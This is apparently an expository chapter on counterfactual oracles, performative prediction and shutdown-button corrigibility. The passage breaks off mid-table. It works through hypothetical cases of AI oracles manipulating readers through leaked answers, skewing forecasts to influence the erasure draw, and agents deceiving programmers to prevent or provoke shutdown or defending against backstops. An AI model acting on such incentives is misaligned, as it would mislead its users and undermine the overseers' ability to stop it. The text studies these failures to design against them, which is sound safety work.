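*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which people never have to go without an answer. The oracle learns from a record of its observations to predict how the world changes. It then uses those predictions to construct a separate model for planning, called the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that would best describe the future of that world and displays it on the real screen.

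Holtman used the same method for an emergency stop button. The button does nothing in the planning world, so an agent that plans there has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it. The agent may still have an indirect reason. For example, if it plans to threaten people, it may want to block their access to the button first.

Holtman's oracle reasons from the false assumption that its screen is blank, so this version resembles a planted belief more than Armstrong's method does. But it avoids the spreading errors of the agent that could not believe Kennedy was shot. The oracle records that people read its last answer and learns from how they reacted. It then builds a new planning world that starts from these accurate observations, again with a blank screen. No evidence can count against the assumption, because the oracle never inferred it from evidence.

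The edit also leaves the past unchanged, as Armstrong's standard for an acceptable edit requires. In the planning world, the designer changes only what appears on the screen, and that change affects only later events. The oracle does not reason backwards about why the screen might be blank, so it draws no false conclusions about whether the office is dark.

The three methods differ in where they put the absence of a reader:

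| | Does the oracle's learned model include readers? | Does it include them when it chooses an answer? | Do people have to lose some answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted belief | No | No | No |
| Changed utilities | Yes | Yes, but nothing is at stake when they read | Yes |
| Holtman's planning world | Yes | No | No |

Holtman's oracle is much closer than Armstrong's to the lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent. It reasons as if the screen were blank for one purpose and keeps accurate beliefs for everything else.

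Holtman had earlier used Armstrong's approach to build a different agent, with a balancing term added to its reward, and found that a counterfactual planner could produce exactly the same behaviour. He preferred the planner because its safety properties are visible in the diagram, whereas the earlier agent required dense proofs. His version also avoids the risk that a small error in the utility function will outweigh the reward tied to a rare erasure, because the screen is always blank in the planning world and the reward for a good answer counts in full.

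The oracle has to learn to predict what people will do after seeing a blank screen, but its real screen is never blank, so its record contains no examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures would supply them, and Holtman interprets those erasures as a kind of experiment that the oracle performs to learn. He suggests that the oracle could also learn from occasions when people received an answer to some other question, since people learn as little about a share price from an answer about rainfall as from a blank screen. This assumes that people with an irrelevant answer behave like people with none, which may not be true if they have come to depend on the oracle and it suddenly stops answering.

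## How accurate the answers are

A counterfactual oracle reports E(F | E), the expected value of the quantity F if the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. But its readers want E(F | not-E, *o*), the expected value once the answer *o* is public. Even if the first value is exactly right, it can mislead them about the second.

The two numbers are equal if readers cannot affect F, as with the date of the next eclipse. They differ when people act on the answer in ways that change F, and people often ask because they intend to act on the answer.

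### Twenty-six invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned their company example into a small experiment with 26 invented companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, by the same rule as before.

The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the company's position and a 0 everywhere else, and returned a forecast of the profit. It learned only from erased episodes, because the others gave it no feedback.

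The network's squared error on the erased episodes fell to zero, but its error on the episodes where people saw the forecast did not. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the remaining error. A fully trained network forecasts the unread profit, *u*. The actual profit after publication is then 0.7*u* + 0.6*u* = 1.3*u*, so the forecast is too low by 0.3*u*:

| Unread profit and forecast | Profit after publication | Squared error | Forecast that would come true |
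|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.5 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| 12 | 15.6 | 12.96 | 21 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column solves *o* = 0.7*u* + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 1.75*u*. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is:

0.09 × (0² + 1² + … + 25²) / 26 = 0.09 × 5,525 / 26 ≈ 19.1

The square root of 19.1 is about 4.4, which is large compared with an average published profit of 16.25. More training would not help, since the network already answers the question it was trained on perfectly. The experiment provides little evidence about real markets, because Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the reaction rule themselves.

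The forecasts would still be useful to an investor, because each is 23% below the profit that follows and so they rank the companies correctly. People could also correct the forecasts by publishing adjusted figures and watching the results. They could discover that a published figure comes true when it is 1.75 times the oracle's. These corrections would give the oracle no reason to manipulate anyone, because it gets no reward when people see its answer. Real investors are unlikely to follow such a regular rule, so corrections would be rougher in practice.

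### When people depend on the oracle

A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 proposal took the objection further, arguing that an oracle's past success makes its later answers less accurate. The more useful an oracle has been, the more people rely on it, and the more its absence disrupts the world. If traders and companies use it to make decisions, a forecast for the erasure world describes markets that have just lost their best source of information. If an army relies on it, the forecast describes what the army's enemies do while its defences are in chaos.

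The company with an unread profit of 6 shows how this could happen. Suppose investors have come to expect a forecast, and its absence alarms them so much that the unread profit falls to 3. The oracle then forecasts 3. If the alarm occurs only when the oracle is silent, the profit after publication is 4.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 6, so the forecast is 50% too low instead of 23%.

The problem is smaller if each erasure hides very little. Erasing one share-price forecast among thousands would hardly disturb a market. But forecasts that affect one another have to be erased or shown together, based on a single random draw, so each erasure hides more.

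The erasure rate also matters. People will probably keep another way of making decisions if they lose one answer in ten, but probably not if they lose one in a million. A higher erasure rate therefore makes the silent world less strange, but it also means losing more answers.

### The cost of rare erasures

Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted their network's error against the number of erased episodes, because it learned from nothing else. This hides how many questions people would have to ask. If the draw erases one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored episodes:

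| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 500 scored episodes | Answers that people read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 499,500 |

People lose 500 answers in every row. A lower rate spreads these losses over more questions, but people then read far more answers from a poorly trained oracle. The 500 scored episodes provide only about 19 for each of the 26 companies, and real questions seldom repeat this regularly.

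The designers could erase every answer during an initial training period, then let people read some. The oracle would learn quickly, but its data would come from a world in which nobody yet depended on it. Holtman's planner uses no deliberate erasures.

### Questions that readers cannot affect

One way to avoid the accuracy problem is to ask only about things that the answer cannot change, such as an eclipse or the contents of a sealed archive. The unread condition then does not reduce accuracy, and it still removes the oracle's reason to give a manipulative answer.

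This rule excludes a lot. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), predictions affect their environment whenever they concern people. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives as examples share-price models, which traders act on, and the property company Zillow's price estimates, which affect what houses sell for. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds election forecasts that change turnout, and climate forecasts that change policy and so eventually the weather.

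An answer can affect the outcome without changing which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle replies or leaves the answer blank. They introduced the condition for their other design, in which people read every answer, but a similar test is useful for the counterfactual oracle.

Suppose someone asks which of the 26 companies will make the largest profit, and naming a company raises its profit by 30% without affecting the others. The counterfactual oracle names the company that would make the most if no one read the answer, with a profit of 25. Publishing the answer raises that profit to 32.5, so the company still leads and the answer is still correct. An oracle rewarded for published answers could instead name the company that would make 20 if no one read the answer, because its profit would rise to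 26 and exceed the leader's 25. Any of the top six companies would make the largest profit if named, so the question is not top answer preserving, although the counterfactual oracle answers it correctly.

### Warnings that people want to prove wrong

People sometimes want a forecast so that they can stop it from coming true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives the examples of predicting illness to cure it and predicting poverty to relieve it. For these purposes, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

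Suppose a hospital asks a counterfactual oracle for a patient's risk of a dangerous infection. The risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat the patient if the forecast is 20% or more. The oracle forecasts 40%, so the doctors treat the patient. The forecast is now 30 points too high, but the patient is better off because of it.

If the doctors read a forecast of 20% or more, the risk becomes 10%, and if they read a lower one, the risk becomes 40%. No forecast can therefore be accurate once they have read it, but a forecast of what the risk would be if they didn't read it has a correct answer.

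*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines a similar quantity for software that advises decision-makers. Its "baseline predictor" forecasts what would happen if nobody deployed the software. This predictor does not minimise the error after deployment, but retraining leaves the predictor roughly unchanged in one setting the paper analyses.

A warning from a counterfactual oracle can fail because it assumes that people will do nothing when the oracle is silent. If the doctors treat everyone as a precaution whenever the oracle is silent, the risk after an erasure is 10%, so the oracle forecasts 10%. The doctors read this forecast and don't treat the patient, whose risk is then 40%. The sharper objection from 2015 is most serious in such cases, because people who depend on warnings have good reason to take precautions when the warnings stop.

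The other weakness is that the oracle learns from patients whose doctors received no warning. With 10,000 patients like this one and a 1% erasure rate, the doctors of about 100 would receive no warning, and about 30 more patients would become infected as a result. A hospital might reasonably refuse to withhold warnings at random.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

For many questions, people want a forecast that accounts for their own reaction to it. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that this was possible, holding that an authoritative economic forecast would always cause activity that made it invalid.

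Three scholars, among them the economist Franco Modigliani, replied in the 1950s that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes. They assumed only that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a graph plots the resulting probability against the published one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Any point where they meet is called a fixed point. For the company's profit, the fixed point is 10.5. The hospital has no fixed point because its curve jumps at 20%.

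*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would not change it. It also gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model.

The company with an unread profit of 6 meets these conditions. Suppose the forecaster publishes 6, observes the profit, publishes that figure the next time, and continues in the same way under identical circumstances:

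| Round | Published forecast | Profit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 |
| 10 | 10.45 | 10.47 |

Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5, because each extra unit in the forecast adds only 0.6 to the profit. If each extra unit added more than 1, the forecasts would move away from the fixed point. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) restates the general result with a number ρ that measures how strongly predictions affect the data. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model.

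Retraining fits each new forecast to outcomes that have already happened, so it also gives the forecaster no direct incentive to steer its readers, as long as the forecaster does not plan for later rounds.

### Why rewarding accuracy after publication fails

A simpler method is to let people read every answer and reward the oracle for accuracy. This works for the company's profit, since 10.5 earns a perfect score. For uncertain events, it generally fails to encourage honest forecasts, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public.

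Suppose the honest forecast for an event is 70%, and every 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2 percentage points. The quadratic score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. The expected score for an honest forecast is 0.580. Reporting about 77% instead raises the true chance to about 71% and the expected score to 0.585.

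Exaggeration raises the score because even a small exaggeration makes the event noticeably more predictable, and predictable events earn higher scores. The resulting error lowers the score very little, since a proper scoring rule is nearly flat around the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way. Under mild assumptions about how readers react, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one.

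Their example of a bank run has three fixed points. If a newspaper's AI announces a probability *p* of a run, the true probability becomes:

*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

If the AI forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the true probability matches the forecast once it is announced. The expected scores under the quadratic rule are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82, so the rule gives the same score to a forecast that leaves the bank probably safe and one that leaves it probably doomed. Announcing that a run is certain raises the true probability to 94.6% and has a higher expected score, 0.892, so the reward favours a forecast that will probably ruin the bank.

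To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated rules for how readers react. The highest-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulations were much simpler than real forecasting, so this average is a rough guide at best.

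For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring report as close to honesty as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly readers react. But the stakes under these rules vary with the probability. A human forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and an AI trained this way might predict poorly wherever the stakes are low. The rules would also still reward some fixed points more than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

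Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend procedures that hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast, such as retraining. The system then does not select a fixed point to raise its score, and which one it reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast. For a bank, this is safer than an oracle that scores better if there is a run, but the bank's survival still depends on the starting forecast.

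Later work has also found limits to this approach. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, stable points may not exist when people act on a threshold, as the doctors do. Even where they exist, finding them can be PPAD-hard when ρ is well above 1, so a fast general method is unlikely. The paper also cites a more positive result by Farina and Perdomo (2026) about no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. A system that picks at random from the models such an algorithm produced is approximately stable, however people react.

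In the hospital, a lottery of this kind could give forecasts just above 20% to two-thirds of the patients and just below 20% to the rest. The average risk would be 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%, so the forecasts would be right on average. But a third of the patients would go without treatment for no medical reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* makes the general point that predictions can always meet strict standards of accuracy while shaping outcomes, but are not always desirable.

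### Forecasts for each possible action

Readers can also ask what will happen if they take a particular action. A charity might ask for the chance of success if it funds project A, and the chance if it funds project B. The charity's choice no longer makes either forecast false, because each applies only if the charity funds that project.

The charity can check only the forecast for the project it funds. Suppose A has a 50% chance of success and B a 5% chance. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 0.5 on average if the charity funds A and 0.905 if it funds B, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. An oracle can therefore raise its average score by claiming that A has no chance of success. The charity then funds B and never tests the false forecast for A.

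Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Chen and others (2014) that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. The oracle then has to forecast the results of every action well, since any of them might be taken. Like the erasures, this makes the oracle honest but has a drawback, because the charity will sometimes fund the worse project.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the lottery by using two predictors in a zero-sum competition, where one's gain is the other's loss. In a simple version, each receives its own score minus its rival's. Two honest predictors then receive 0 whichever project the charity chooses, so neither benefits from steering it towards B. Suppose the charity acts on the higher forecast for each project. If one predictor gives A no chance while the other honestly gives it 50%, the charity still funds A. The dishonest predictor scores 0 on average and its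 rival 0.5, so it receives −0.5 instead of the 0 it would have received for an honest forecast.

The paper proves that zero-sum competition, and only zero-sum competition, removes predictors' incentive to influence the choice of action. In its toy experiments, models trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to influence outcomes, even in environments that rewarded doing so.

Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if the answer affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. If the charity publishes a forecast that project A will probably fail, the project's staff may resign before the charity decides anything, so the forecast would also have to be conditional on its own publication.

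### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors use conditional forecasts of this kind in their proposal for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. They introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents. To keep it from influencing the world, they suggested training it on an objective that does not depend on real-world interactions, or restricting it to counterfactual questions.

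Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the first of these options in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their model, the Predictor, learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The data separate observed facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" appears only as something a particular person said. The Predictor can then learn about people's goals and falsehoods without adopting them.

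The Predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what would happen after people read its answers. Armstrong starts with an oracle that maximises reward and removes its stake in the worlds where people read the answer. Bengio and colleagues try to build a system that never has such a stake, so they don't need erasures to control its incentives.

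Their design treats each published prediction as an action with effects of its own. The Predictor can estimate the probability of an event if the system publishes 10%, if it publishes 20%, and so on. A separate program, called the scaffold, looks for a figure that the Predictor would still endorse after taking its publication into account. The same approach would give different results in the three examples used here:

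- For the company, the Predictor would expect a profit of 4.2 + 0.6*q* after the system publishes *q*, so the scaffold would publish 10.5.
- For the bank, the scaffold would find fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues want it to choose by explicit rules that people can inspect, and a sensible rule would select 10%.
- For the hospital, there is no fixed point, so the scaffold would look for the smallest remaining error. That is a forecast of 20%, which leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%.

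The designers then choose openly between a bank run and a sound bank, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' score-maximising oracle would choose whichever gave it the better score. The scaffold can also withhold a prediction if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar use of the Predictor when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer of software compares them with safety limits before letting the agent proceed.

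The Predictor needs evidence about how people react to predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data. Those results may not carry over to a national economy. Bengio and colleagues also allow a later training run to use records of what happened after people read earlier predictions, so later versions of the Predictor would learn from a world that earlier versions had influenced.

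The safety argument is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that the product should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and nothing in training rewards coordination. They have not measured either number. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that result from too little data or computing power.

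## Whether the behaviour stays consistent

The proof that a counterfactual oracle ignores its readers depends on three assumptions: the oracle has no evidence about the result of the draw that decides whether its answer is erased, it cannot affect that result, and it is the only oracle whose answers matter. If any of these assumptions fails, the oracle may act on its as-if belief in ways its designers did not intend.

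### Evidence that somebody read the answer

Armstrong had accepted that an oracle acting as if the draw had erased its answer may start to manipulate people once one of them replies, because it then acts as if the text had escaped through some hidden channel. He argued that the oracle gives this possibility almost no weight until someone replies.

Suppose a plain answer earns 0.9 after an erasure, and a manipulative one, Z, earns nothing unless a hidden channel exists, in which case it earns M. If the chance of a hidden channel given an erasure, P(Y | X), is one in a billion, the oracle compares:

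- plain answer: 0.9
- manipulative answer: 0.000000001 × M

If the highest possible reward is 1, Z is worth a billionth of a point and the oracle answers plainly. Without an upper limit on the reward, Z is worth more than a plain answer once M exceeds 900 million. The designer must therefore limit the reward as well as keep P(Y | X) small.

Some scoring rules have no such limit. The rules −(F − *o*)² and 2F*o* − *o*² have the same best answer *o* as long as the oracle cannot change the outcome F, but a hidden channel would let it do so. Suppose the oracle expects a share price of 7. Under the second rule, answering 8 instead lowers its expected score from 49 to 48. If that answer could leak and drive the price to a billion, the score would be about 16 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of this adds about 16 points to the expected score, so the oracle would answer 8. The squared-error rule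 never gives a score above zero, so under it the oracle has no reason to seek enormous prices.

A limited reward still leaves room for small distortions, because the oracle need not choose between a good forecast and a manipulative one. It can shift a good forecast slightly. Suppose the price is uncertain, with an expected squared error of 100 for an honest forecast. Shifting the forecast by *d* costs *d*² after an ordinary erasure. At best, if the shifted figure leaks and makes itself come true, it saves the whole 100. The shift is worthwhile if *d*² is less than about P(Y | X) × 100:

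| Chance of a hidden channel after an erasure | Largest worthwhile shift in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32 |

The case in the last row is plausible because the automatic system stores the erased answer for months, and an engineer might read a backup or a log file. One of Armstrong's critics raised a related worry, that the oracle would give serious weight to the possibility that users can see its message before it enters the noisy channel. The designers can reduce the risk by guarding the stored answer and by rounding forecasts to whole cents, which leaves the oracle little room to shift them to its advantage.

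These limits no longer help once a message quoting the answer has arrived. Suppose the draw erases 1% of answers, and a stranger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of quoting the text by luck. If the answer was erased, a hidden channel is now 1,000 times more likely than a lucky guess to explain the message. The oracle therefore plans for the hidden channel, although it puts the odds at about 100 billion to one that its answer arrived in the ordinary way.

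The counterfactual oracle never reaches this point, because it shuts down before anyone reads a delivered answer. A person therefore can't read a reply and ask the same running system a follow-up question, as in an ordinary conversation. They would have to ask a new oracle, with a new draw. That oracle can safely know that people read the previous answer, because its reward depends only on whether the new draw erases its own answer.

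### Facts settled before the draw

Armstrong's standard for a planted belief, that it should alter expectations about later events but not earlier ones, applies to an erasure too. For an event B before the draw and an event A after it:

P(B | X) ≈ P(B), while P(A | X) may differ from P(A)

Suppose the designers used accidental network failures instead of a random draw. Storms happen on one day in ten. The network loses an answer on 10% of stormy days and 1% of calm ones. The probability of a storm, given a lost answer, is:

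(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.01 / 0.019 ≈ 53%

An oracle rewarded only for answers that get lost would forecast train delays as if a storm were more likely than not. Most people who read its answers would get a wrong forecast, even though its beliefs about the weather would be accurate.

A scrambling point, such as a random device, prevents this. If the device erases 1% of answers whatever the weather, the probability of a storm given an erasure stays at 10%. Armstrong described the agent that cannot believe Kennedy was shot as the mirror image of this case. In the Kennedy case, two different pasts lead to the same evidence, whereas the oracle's designers want one past that leads to two different futures. The designers have the advantage that they can build the scrambling point themselves, which is why Armstrong's examples use noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes.

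The random step need not be perfect. If a device erases 1.1% of answers on hot days and 0.9% on cool ones, and half of all days are hot, an erasure raises the probability of a hot day only from 50% to 55%. The step need not be truly random either, as long as the oracle cannot work out how the result depends on earlier events. But a very capable oracle might work this out even if the process looked unpredictable to its designers.

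Computers often generate "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, such as the time on the clock. An oracle that can compute the formula can work out which starting times lead to an erasure, and it acts as if its question had arrived at one of them. This is mostly harmless for a question about share prices, but it would be much worse if the designers took the starting value from the market. If the draw erased an answer whenever the morning's trading volume was among the highest 1%, the oracle would forecast afternoon prices as if it were a day of panic buying or selling.

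If the oracle also knows the actual starting value, it can predict the result of the draw. When it expects its answer to be delivered, it then has no reason to answer well. It may also be able to choose the result. If the draw is based on the clock, an oracle that controls when it answers could wait for a millisecond that gives the result it prefers.

### When the oracle can affect the draw

The oracle's reward is R = I_E × S, so it receives zero when people read the answer. An erasure is therefore better for the oracle than delivery if its expected score is positive, and worse if it is negative. Once the oracle can influence the draw, the choice between scoring rules, which did not matter before, determines whether it has an incentive to make an erasure more or less likely.

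Under the squared-error rule, with an expected score of −100 and a 1% chance of erasure, an honest answer has an expected reward of −1. The oracle might be able to halve the chance of erasure by giving a different answer, for example if the draw depends on the length of the text. An answer that is off by *d* would then have an expected reward of 0.005 × (−100 − *d*²). This is better than −1 for any error smaller than 10, so the oracle would give up a good deal of accuracy to make its answer less likely to be scored.

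Under the rule 2F*o* − *o*², an honest forecast of 7 has an expected score of 49, which gives the oracle an incentive to make erasure more likely. If it could raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 2%, it would accept an error of up to about 4.9 in its forecast to do so.

One reader pointed out that even a tiny chance of influencing the event could dominate the agent's plans. If an agent gains nothing in worlds where Kennedy was shot, it might respond to evidence of the shooting by looking for ways to change whether it happened. This might require very strange physics, but an undetectable conspiracy to fake the shooting is also extremely improbable.

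Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the same problem for an AI with a shutdown button. The agent pursues its ordinary goal unless somebody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a fixed payoff, *c*, for shutting down. They proved that if *c* is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep people from pressing the button, and if *c* is too high, it will accept a loss to have the button pressed.

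For example, suppose the agent's normal course of action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. By deceiving its programmers, it can lower that chance to 30% or raise it to 70%. Either deception takes effort and reduces the value of its ordinary work to 9. Its expected utilities are:

| Payoff for shutting down | Normal course | Deceive to prevent a press | Deceive to cause a press |
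|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

The agent deceives people if *c* is below 6.5 or above 11.5. The safe range narrows as the agent loses less by deceiving people, and when it loses nothing, only *c* = 10 removes the incentive to deceive in both directions. Soares and colleagues likewise set *c* in their simple model to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

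Setting the payoff too high may be the more dangerous mistake. If the agent cannot press the button itself, it might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press it. An oracle could have a similar incentive if a person, rather than a random device, decided which answers to withhold. If its expected score were positive, it might gain by writing something alarming enough to be withheld.

### Balancing the two sides for every history

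A compensating constant is the number that makes the agent indifferent between the two results. *Utility vs Probability* explains that utility scaling could omit this constant only because the agent had no influence over X. Once the agent can change the probability of X, adding the same amount to every utility in the X-worlds changes how strongly it prefers X.

Making the average utility with X equal to the average without it does not guarantee that the AI stays indifferent to X. In the post's example, X is a coin landing heads, and someone the AI dislikes bets on the coin. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 10 to this person losing and −10 to them winning, and expects them to pick either side with equal probability. Before the bet, heads and tails are both worth 0 on average. If the person then bets on heads, heads is worth −10 and tails is worth 10, so the AI has an incentive to tamper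 with the coin.

Armstrong had dealt with this in his 2010 paper by calculating a separate constant for each possible history up to the event. Let *h* be a history, and U(*h*, heads) and U(*h*, tails) the agent's expected utilities if the coin lands each way after it. The designer leaves the tails-worlds alone and gives each heads-world the new utility:

*v* = *u* − U(*h*, heads) + U(*h*, tails)

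The average of *u* over the heads-worlds is U(*h*, heads), which cancels the second term. The average of *v* is therefore U(*h*, tails), the same as for the worlds where the coin lands tails. The bet works out as follows:

| What the person bets on | Original utility of heads | Original utility of tails | Constant added to heads | New utility of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −10 | 10 | +20 | 10 |
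| Tails | 10 | −10 | −20 | −10 |

The AI still cares which way the person bets, but once they have bet, it has no reason to influence how the coin lands. Armstrong proved that until the coin lands, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of heads.

The drawback is that the designer now needs the agent's own probabilities, which utility scaling did not require, because U(*h*, heads) is an expectation that only the agent can calculate. People also could not list all the relevant histories. Armstrong noted that leaving that task to the AI might be dangerous, though he showed that the corrections can start out coarse. The AI can treat two histories as one and separate them later without invalidating its earlier calculations. People with a rough version of its utility function could also check that the two sides balance.

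He recommended using a quantum measurement as the event. Its probability stays fixed, and the AI cannot discover beforehand that one result is impossible. If it did, calculating the formula would require averaging utility over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

The same correction can be applied to an oracle. Let *s*(*o*) be the score the oracle expects for answer *o* after an erasure. Instead of zero, a delivered answer earns *s*(*o*), fixed before anyone reads it. The total expected reward is:

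P(E) × *s*(*o*) + P(not-E) × *s*(*o*) = *s*(*o*)

The probability of erasure no longer appears in the calculation, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it, and the best answer is the same as before. Readers' reactions don't affect the calculation either, because the oracle receives its reward before they react. But an oracle that reported its own *s*(*o*) would report the highest figure it could, so the designers would have to extract the true figure from its model.

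Armstrong and O'Rourke describe ways to avoid relying on the event the agent can influence. Their "policy counterfactual" replaces that event with whether it would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The robot at the concert is then rewarded for serving drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked for proof of age. Handing out extra wristbands cannot change that, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

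The drawback is that the real wristband no longer controls the reward, which is a problem if people want to use the event to direct the agent. The proposed solution for such cases, a "causal counterfactual", ties the reward to rarer events that the agent cannot affect and that guarantee the wristband's status. In the example, these events are a person checking a customer who has valid proof of age and a person checking one who does not.

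A simpler approach is to make the draw at a fixed time after the answer is due, in a separate device that receives no information from the oracle. Then neither the wording nor the timing of the answer affects the draw.

### Bets on the draw

Even without any influence over X, an agent whose utility is constant in the other worlds will bet on X at any odds, like the agent in the earlier coin toss, and such bets can ruin it. Suppose an agent values money, but only if X happens, and X has a 1% chance. Somebody offers it a ticket that pays 1 cent if X happens and costs $1 million if it does not:

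- expected change in the agent's money: 0.01 × $0.01 − 0.99 × $1,000,000 ≈ −$990,000
- expected gain that the agent counts: 0.01 × $0.01 = $0.0001

The agent accepts, although it knows it will probably lose a million dollars. Anyone who understood its utility function could keep offering it such tickets until it had nothing left.

A pure oracle is less exposed because it has no bank account, but it could still waste whatever resources it controls. If it can order computing time, it would run up any bill that falls due only if its answer is delivered, in exchange for a tiny improvement in its score if the answer is erased. The designers therefore have to cap its resources from outside.

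For agents that act in the world, the problem is harder to avoid. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah suggested an approach called counterfactual corrigibility for an AI with a shutdown button. The AI scores each policy in two imagined cases, one where an outside intervention presses the button and one where it leaves the button unpressed:

score = *a* × (value if pressed) + (1 − *a*) × (value if unpressed)

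The weight *a* is fixed, so the AI cannot gain by manipulating the button, but it also ignores evidence about whether the button will be pressed. Suppose *a* is one half and money is useful to the AI whether or not the button is pressed. The AI sees a person put a finger on the button, which means a press is 99% likely. If someone then offers it a coupon worth $1 if the button stays unpressed, the AI will pay up to 50 cents for it, even though the coupon's expected value is about 1 cent.

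The same fixed weight makes the AI resist backstops, meaning other ways of stopping it if the button fails. When it sees a person's finger on the button, it still gives half its weight to the case where the button does not go down. It may imagine that the button has jammed and that the person will try to take the AI apart instead. In that case its goal is still to manufacture chairs, so it spends resources defending itself.

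A revised version lets the AI learn from the finger. The weight on a press rises to 99%, so the coupon is worth about a cent and the AI has little reason to prepare for a jammed button. But overconfidence then becomes a danger. If a faulty model makes the AI almost certain that nobody will press the button, it gives shutdown almost no weight and may resist when somebody presses it. This is a serious defect because the button exists to stop a malfunctioning AI.

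A compromise gives the shutdown case a guaranteed minimum weight and lets evidence move the rest. With a minimum of 5%, an AI that is rightly certain the button won't be pressed would still pay up to 5 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if it is. It would still make some bad bets, but much smaller ones. These matter little if shutting down takes few resources, since the AI then doesn't need to save resources for it. In a dangerous environment, however, guaranteeing that the shutdown works could still take a lot of resources. The AI might also become too curious about the button, and even interrogate the person to find out whether they meant to press it.

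*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that a better formula will not remove the conflict. It considers two conditions. Under "weak indifference", the agent will not give up utility to change the probability of an event. It prefers an action that gives it more utility both if the event happens and if it does not, even if the action changes that probability. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

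Four actions show the clash. Suppose the event is a shutdown:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
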